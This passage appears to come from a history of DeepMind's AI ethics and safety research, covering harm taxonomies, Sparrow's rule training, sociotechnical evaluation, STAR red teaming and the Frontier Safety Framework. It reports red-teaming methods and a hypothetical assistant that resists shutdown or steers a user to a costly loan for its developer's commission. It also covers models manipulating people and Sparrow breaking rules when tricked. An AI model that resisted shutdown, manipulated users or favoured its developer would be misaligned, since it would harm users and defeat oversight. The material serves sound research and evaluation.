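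In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose the rule that helped the worst-off. In the second study, with 890 people, the veil multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6. An effect of that size would, for example, raise the share of people choosing the rule from 50% to about 72%. The veil multiplied the odds by 9.3, 2.2 and 4.5 in the other three studies that showed the effect. The effect remained in the third study, which replaced the written description with a game in which people steered a figure around a field for 60 seconds.

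The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, among participants who had chosen the rule that helped the worst-off and now stood to gain by dropping it, 66% of the veil group kept it, compared with 30% of the control group. Among those who had chosen the rule for collecting the most trees and now had a reason to drop it, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept it.

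Whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choices predicted those choices far better than their politics or attitude to risk did. Weidinger and colleagues concluded that the veil leads people to think about fairness, not just to be cautious. But participants explained their choices after making them, so some may have been justifying decisions they had made for other reasons.

The fifth study produced the most awkward result. The veil made no significant difference to participants' choices when the researchers labelled the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of their effects. Much of the veil's effect may therefore depend on words such as "most disadvantaged". All the participants lived in the United Kingdom, and they had only two rules to choose from, with a harvest bonus of at most £1.50. The studies support using the veil to choose how an AI system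 should share out its help, but they provide little evidence on whether it would work for questions of privacy or honesty, which don't involve sharing anything out.

### Twenty-one ways a language model can cause harm

While Gabriel was working on what AI should do, a larger group at DeepMind was listing the risks of language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks in six areas.

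| Area | Risks | Example | Main source of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | A model assumes that every family has a mother, a father and a child | Training text that is hateful or overrepresents some groups |
| Information hazards | 3 | It reveals private data | Private data in the training text, and the model's skill at inference |
| Misinformation harms | 3 | It gives bad medical advice | A training method poorly suited to telling true from false |
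| Malicious uses | 4 | A criminal uses it to write personalised scams | People who intend harm |
| Human-computer interaction harms | 3 | A user trusts it too much because it seems human | Training goals and product design |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | 4 | It undermines the livelihoods of creative workers | Wide use, with benefits and costs unevenly spread |

The 23 authors worked on the list from autumn 2020 to summer 2021. They gathered risks from research in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, and from civil society reports and the news, then added others from their own experience. They marked each risk as "observed" if there was already evidence of it and "anticipated" if not. In a revised version in 2022, they kept six areas but renamed some, and the last became "Environmental and Socioeconomic Harms", as reproduced in *The AI risk repository*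 (2024).

The column on sources was meant to help people choose remedies. If a model leaks private data that was in its training text, engineers can remove the data from that text and also restrict who uses the model. Weidinger and colleagues warned that a remedy for one harm can worsen another. For instance, filtering out toxic speech can make a model work less well for some social groups.

The paper's authors included Gabriel, Isaac and the unit's former co-lead, Legassick, as well as Geoffrey Irving and Zac Kenton, who worked on AI safety. The paper is therefore good evidence that the two fields worked together, but it also shows where the cooperation stopped. It left out risks that depended on abilities several years away or on superintelligence as Bostrom had described it. That excluded loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. The paper referred readers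 to separate work on AI safety, some of it by Kenton.

This was a defensible limit for a guide to the models of 2021. Still, the paper already had a label for harms that nobody had yet observed, and it could have included early forms of loss of control under that label. Anyone who took the list as complete would have had no reason to test for these early forms.

### Sparrow and the use of written rules

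DeepMind trained Sparrow, a chatbot it described in September 2022, to address some of these concerns. Sparrow was mainly the safety researchers' project, and Irving was one of its leaders. The researchers wrote 23 rules, such as "don't make threatening statements", after studying existing work on language harms and consulting experts, according to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022).

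The training had three steps:

1. People compared several answers to the same question and picked the best. From their choices, the team trained a model to predict which answers people would prefer.
2. Other conversations were red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults. Participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule, and the team used the results to train a second model to detect violations.
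3. Sparrow then learned by reinforcement learning, with both models supplying the reward.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reported that asking people about one rule at a time produced more precise judgements than asking whether an answer was good in general. After training, the dialogue agent Sparrow broke its rules 8% of the time when people tried to trick it, while the original model broke them about three times as often. On factual questions, participants judged that Sparrow gave a plausible answer supported by evidence 78% of the time.

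The rules did not remove bias, and on some measures the training made it worse. One likely reason is that each rule applies to a single answer, but bias may appear only across thousands of them. For example, a chatbot can keep describing doctors as men without any single answer breaking a rule.

DeepMind never treated Sparrow as a product. In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Irving described it as a proof of concept that was not ready for release. DeepMind also called Sparrow's rules preliminary and wrote that a better set would need the views of users and affected groups. The engineers were now facing Gabriel's question about who should choose, but DeepMind and the experts it consulted still chose the rules for Sparrow.

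Sparrow's rules outlasted the chatbot. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic thinks Apple's business terms could be good for humanity*, Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, published in 2023, drew on them as well as on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Sparrow's developers had people judge whether an answer broke a rule, while Anthropic had the model criticise and revise its own answers using the constitution's principles.

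Later practice moved partly away from such lists. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Anthropic researchers tested a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and found that the largest models could learn harmless behaviour from it. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list with a long document that describes Claude's values and the reasons for them (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic kept a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous cases. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is still a collection of principles and rules with different levels of authority, according to *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*.

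One weakness of lists is that their principles can conflict. A question about a neighbour's criminal record, for example, may set honesty against privacy, and whoever judges the answers has to decide which matters more. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this freedom "alignment discretion" and warns that a published list can make the process look more ethical than it is. Sparrow's influence on Anthropic's first constitution is well documented, but by 2026 Sparrow was at most one of several influences on the methods in use.

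### From one user to society

In 2024 Gabriel led *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a much larger report on assistants that can plan and act for their users. It was the work of the successor teams, and Manyika, the former Fellow, was its last-named author. Gabriel's six targets had mostly concerned one person and one machine, but the report treats alignment as a relation among the assistant, its user, its developer and society. It counts an assistant as misaligned if it unduly favours one of them at another's expense.

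If the assistant takes money from the mother's savings to solve the man's rent problem, it favours the user over someone else. If it steers him to an expensive loan because the lender pays its developer a commission, it favours the developer over the user. If it resists being switched off so that it can finish the task, it puts its own goal ahead of everyone. An ethicist might have studied the commission, and a safety researcher might have studied the resistance to shutdown, but this account treats both as the same kind of failure. It therefore covers loss of control, which the 2021 list left out.

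The framework does not specify how much weight each party should have. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and his colleague Geoff Keeling tried to supply a basis for deciding. They argued that neither alignment with human intentions nor the popular formula that AI should be "helpful, honest and harmless" gives enough guidance when a system deals with many people in different settings, or takes seriously the need to justify what the system does. They proposed treating alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims. This keeps the 2020 concern with fair procedures but shifts attention from a system's values to what the people it affects could reasonably demand of it.

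*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) raised questions about safety, relationships between people and machines, and social coordination. Gabriel was also one of many co-authors of *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which proposed aligning institutions along with AI. *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, an undated comment by Gabriel and Franklin, suggested that impartial deliberation could help identify principles for AI and guide a system's own moral reasoning.

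By 2026 the sceptic's objection had returned in a new form, that a language model's fluent advice on ethics does not prove it is following any values. The subtitle of *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) refers to agents that "Lack the Prerequisites for Coherent Alignment". Google DeepMind researchers and the philosopher Joshua May of the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) addressed the same problem in a paper in *Nature*. According to UAB, they distinguished moral performance, which is giving an appropriate answer, from moral competence, which is giving it because of the considerations that make it appropriate. They argued that existing tests measure only moral performance.

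## 2023 to 2026: Testing AI's effects on people and society, and the move out of DeepMind

Tests of a model's answers also leave out what people do with those answers. For example, the harm from a chatbot's wrong medical advice depends on whether users check it with a pharmacist. From 2023, the successor teams, by then part of Google DeepMind, argued for sociotechnical evaluation, which tests an AI system both on its own and together with the people who use it and the society it affects. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) is the main statement of the idea. All 13 authors, including Gabriel and Isaac, worked at Google DeepMind.

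### Three layers of testing

Weidinger and colleagues divided testing into three layers, each taking in more of a system's surroundings. For false medical advice, the layers would look like this:

| Layer | Question | Ways to find out | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often does the chatbot give wrong advice? | Fixed sets of questions, marking by doctors, red teaming | The model's developer |
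| Human interaction | Do people believe the advice and act on it? | Experiments, user studies, monitoring of real use | The company that builds the product |
| Systemic impact | What happens to public health, and to trust in doctors, when millions use it? | Pilot releases, impact assessments, forecasts | Governments and other outside bodies |

An example with invented numbers shows how testing only the capability layer can mislead. Chatbot A gives a wrong dose in 4 answers out of 100, but it sounds so confident that users follow three-quarters of its wrong answers. Chatbot B gives a wrong dose in 10 answers out of 100, but it tells users to check the packet, and they follow only a fifth of its wrong answers. A capability test would rank A as safer, although 3 in 100 of its users follow a wrong dose, compared with 2 in 100 of B's. If ten million people each ask A one question, 300,000 will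 follow a wrong dose unless a doctor or pharmacist catches the mistake. Testing at the systemic layer would cover whether anyone does.

The idea came from safety engineering. Engineers used to check each part of a machine for faults and treat those checks as proof that the whole machine was safe. That method fails when software and people can interact in many unplanned ways.

This division of responsibility is convenient for AI companies because it leaves the broadest harms mainly to others. However, Weidinger and colleagues said that everyone shared some responsibility for every layer. They also acknowledged that product companies may hold private data on how people use a system, which would put them in a key position to study its effects on society.

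### Which tests were missing

Weidinger and colleagues collected every evaluation they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023, and sorted them using an updated version of the 2021 list of harms. Three-quarters of the evaluations assessed only text. Of the 83 that dealt with how AI represents different groups, 17% measured links between occupations and gender, and treated gender as either male or female.

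A list of what one group happens to know is a weak basis for a survey, so the team did it again more systematically. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and companies' technical reports, and invited submissions from other researchers. They found more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023, and the same three gaps:

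- **Type of output.** Four evaluations covered audio and none covered video.
- **Type of risk.** Ninety-five covered representation and toxic content, while malicious use, harm to people's autonomy, and social and environmental harm had far fewer.
- **Context.** Most examined a model's output in isolation, and few studied its users or its effects on society.

The search covered only English-language publications, and companies may run tests they never publish. Having many tests for a risk also doesn't prove that they cover it well. For example, Weidinger and colleagues described a test for harmful stereotypes that included the harmless pair "Norwegian" and "salmon".

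### STAR: choosing who attacks and who judges

The successor teams applied some of these ideas to red teaming. Companies often let testers attack a model however they like, so many testers try the same tricks and leave other weaknesses unexplored. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) used a computer to generate each tester's instructions from up to five elements: which rule to try to make the model break, how aggressively to attack, what kind of use to imitate, a topic, and sometimes a group to target by race, gender or both.

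In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations with an unnamed proprietary model. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken". Medical professionals rated conversations about medicine, and members of the targeted group normally rated those involving hate speech and stereotypes. If the two ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both raters' reasons and gave a separate judgement.

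To test whether matching raters to the targeted group mattered, the researchers also gave some conversations to raters from outside it. Members of the group judged that the model broke the rule in 45% of cases. The figure for outsiders is unclear, because the paper gives 30% in its text and 39% in a table. The difference was statistically significant for hate speech, at 50% against 41%, but not for stereotypes. Members were more likely to object to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudice.

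A higher rate of objections does not prove that members of a group judge more accurately, since no independent measure of what counts as hateful exists. Weidinger and colleagues argued that experience of discrimination is a form of expertise and that the people a remark targets have the strongest claim to judge it. A majority vote among mixed raters could override their view.

Matching the attackers made no significant difference. Instructions that combined race and gender revealed that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Separate tests would have missed this, because the model showed no significant difference by race or gender alone.

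STAR was better at reaching its chosen targets than at imitating ordinary use. The researchers found that about 30% of a sample of conversations flagged as bad by real users concerned advice and recommendations, compared with about 1% of STAR's conversations. The exercise was in English only, and the comparison with earlier red teaming used existing data rather than a controlled experiment.

### Slow, costly and hard to attribute

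A developer can run an automated test on every new version of a model, but an experiment with people may take weeks and a study of effects on society may take years. By then, the company may have replaced the model. It may also be impossible to tell which system caused a harm, since a patient who takes the wrong dose may have consulted two chatbots, a search engine and a friend.

Weidinger and colleagues conceded much of this in 2023. They described a trade-off between realism and cost, and pointed to the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people had suspected long before there was good evidence. They also cited the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to change early on, when people know least about its effects.

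They replied that quick, cheap tests may measure the wrong thing, so developers need a mix of methods. Before a product is released, researchers can study why people trust a machine or examine the economic effects of a comparable technology. They can also use slower studies to check whether the quick tests predict anything. Where doubt remains, the company should monitor the system after release and be ready to suspend it.

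The reply works well for human interaction. Researchers can use a randomized experiment to attribute a change in people's beliefs to one model, and Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) noted in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* that several leading laboratories were already running experiments with users. The reply is less convincing for effects on society, because a company can rarely use a forecast based on an older technology to decide whether to release a particular model next month.

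That problem calls for lasting institutions as well as better experiments. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) drew three lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals, where safety testing is more mature: measures must apply to real-world performance, researchers must keep refining them, and the field needs established institutions and norms. The paper's authors came from Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and several universities as well as Google DeepMind, so by 2025 this kind of testing had support well beyond the company.

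### Citation, borrowed categories and changed practice

Citations are the easiest evidence of influence to find, but also the weakest. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites Weidinger's work for a broad definition of safety. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the 2021 harms paper and the three-layer paper as references in its 2024 guide to generative AI risks. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence written for governments, also cites the three-layer paper. None of these citations shows that anyone tested a system differently as a result.

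The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks, borrowed more. It used the 2022 version of DeepMind's list of harms as the starting point for its own categories, then adjusted that list to fit dozens of others. This is the clearest outside adoption of the successor teams' work, though MIT adopted only the list and not the three layers.

Evidence of changed practice comes mostly from inside Google. In their 2024 report, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues described how the company tested its Gemini models. Developers used one set of tests to improve a model during development. Before release, the company ran separate "assurance" tests with questions the developers had not seen, so that they could not train the model to pass. The Responsibility and Safety Council, the internal review body, found that the company needed better ways to measure bias in models that handle both images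 and text, and staff then developed new tests. In this case, ethical review led to a traceable change in what engineers measured, though the account comes from the people who did the work.

According to the same report, Google DeepMind briefed the British and American AI safety institutes on its methods. Irving, who had worked on Sparrow and the 2021 list, later joined the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The ideas could have reached government through these contacts, but the contacts do not show that the institute adopted the three layers.

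### Did ethics and safety researchers meet?

The two groups wrote the 2024 report together. Its senior authors were Isaac and Allan Dafoe, who worked on the governance of advanced AI. The report covered both racial bias and help with biological weapons. It said that different communities usually studied these risks but that the methods for testing them were largely the same. The three layers apply to both risks. For dangerous biological information, researchers can test whether a model produces it, how hard it is for a person to use, and how a resulting hazard might spread.

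Rules that affect a model's release are a harder test of whether the two groups' work came together. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The company also sets lower alert thresholds to give it some warning before a model reaches a critical level. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the Gemini 2.5 model had reached none of the critical levels.

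In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A company representative said the new tests included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company also said the level drew on its earlier research into AI manipulation. That research probably included a 2024 paper by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues, including the ethicist Keeling and the safety researchers Kenton and Everitt.

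In one such test, a study from March 2026, researchers recorded participants' attitudes and then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group received material that did not come from AI, another used a model that the researchers had explicitly steered, and the third used a model without explicit steering. The researchers then measured participants' attitudes and behaviour again (Google DeepMind, 2026).

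*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. It reported that results differed by subject and country, and that a model that tried to manipulate people more often was not always more successful at it. A developer who only counted manipulative sentences could therefore misjudge the danger, as the three-layer paper had argued in general terms.

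The two communities' concerns did overlap here, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers only part of what worried the ethicists. Version 3.1 lists manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, but the 2023 list of harms also included a case with no malicious user, in which a personalised assistant persuades someone to harm themselves. The framework also has no capability level for gradual effects on society, such as a loss of trust in public information.

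Outside reviewers found other weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praised the company for involving several bodies in risk decisions and for being the only one to set graded thresholds for misalignment. But the framework lacked an internal audit and an executive responsible for managing risk, did not commit the company to testing at fixed intervals, and gave little detail on how staff could raise concerns. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a governance section, which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called "thin".

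### The transfer to global affairs

In late August 2026, news emerged that Google would move an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind to the global affairs division, which handles Google's lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September.

The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied chatbots' psychological effects on users, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarised reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some staff feared that they would lose their independence and their access to the work of Gemini's developers. Without that access, they feared, they would not know enough to ask the right research questions. Several asked to join research teams staying in Google DeepMind,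 but the company refused. The account names none of the people involved, so it does not show where Weidinger, Isaac or Gabriel ended up.

Google denied that its safety work would suffer. It said many of its teams worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would give them more influence over models and products.

In April 2024, two years earlier, Google had moved responsible AI teams in the opposite direction, from its research division into Google DeepMind. It also gave the opposite reason, writing in *Building for our AI future* that the teams were moving "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The staff who objected in 2026 made much the same argument.

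Some distance from developers can be useful, and the three-layer paper recommended separating evaluators from the people who build a model so that developers cannot tailor it to the tests. But it also said that evaluators need resources and that their results must reach decision-makers in time to influence decisions. A lobbying division is an awkward place for such a team, because a study showing that a chatbot harms its users could weaken the division's case to governments. Whether the move does damage will depend on the team's access to unreleased models and its freedom to publish.

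The transfer followed a change in leadership. In August, in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis described a new role in which he would work on AGI strategy and advise Koray Kavukcuoglu and Google DeepMind's other leaders. The company is still interested in ethical questions, since it has been hiring philosophers and there is a new DeepMind Institute, but philosophers cannot replace a team that tests models before release.

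### Weapons and military contracts

The successor teams had even less control over who Google sold its technology to. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms, but the company dropped both pledges in February 2025. In a joint post explaining Google's position, Hassabis and Manyika, a former Fellow of the unit, argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

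Some of the company's researchers disagreed. Alex Turner, who worked on alignment at Google DeepMind, resigned in 2026 over its military contracts. Current and former employees described a "bruising internal fight" over defence work, according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026).

The 2017 promise of "meaningful human control" matters most in military contracts, where the decision may be whether to kill someone. The company's ethical reviewers were poorly placed to enforce that promise, because Google had removed the weapons ban from its AI principles. The Responsibility and Safety Council could have used that ban to object.
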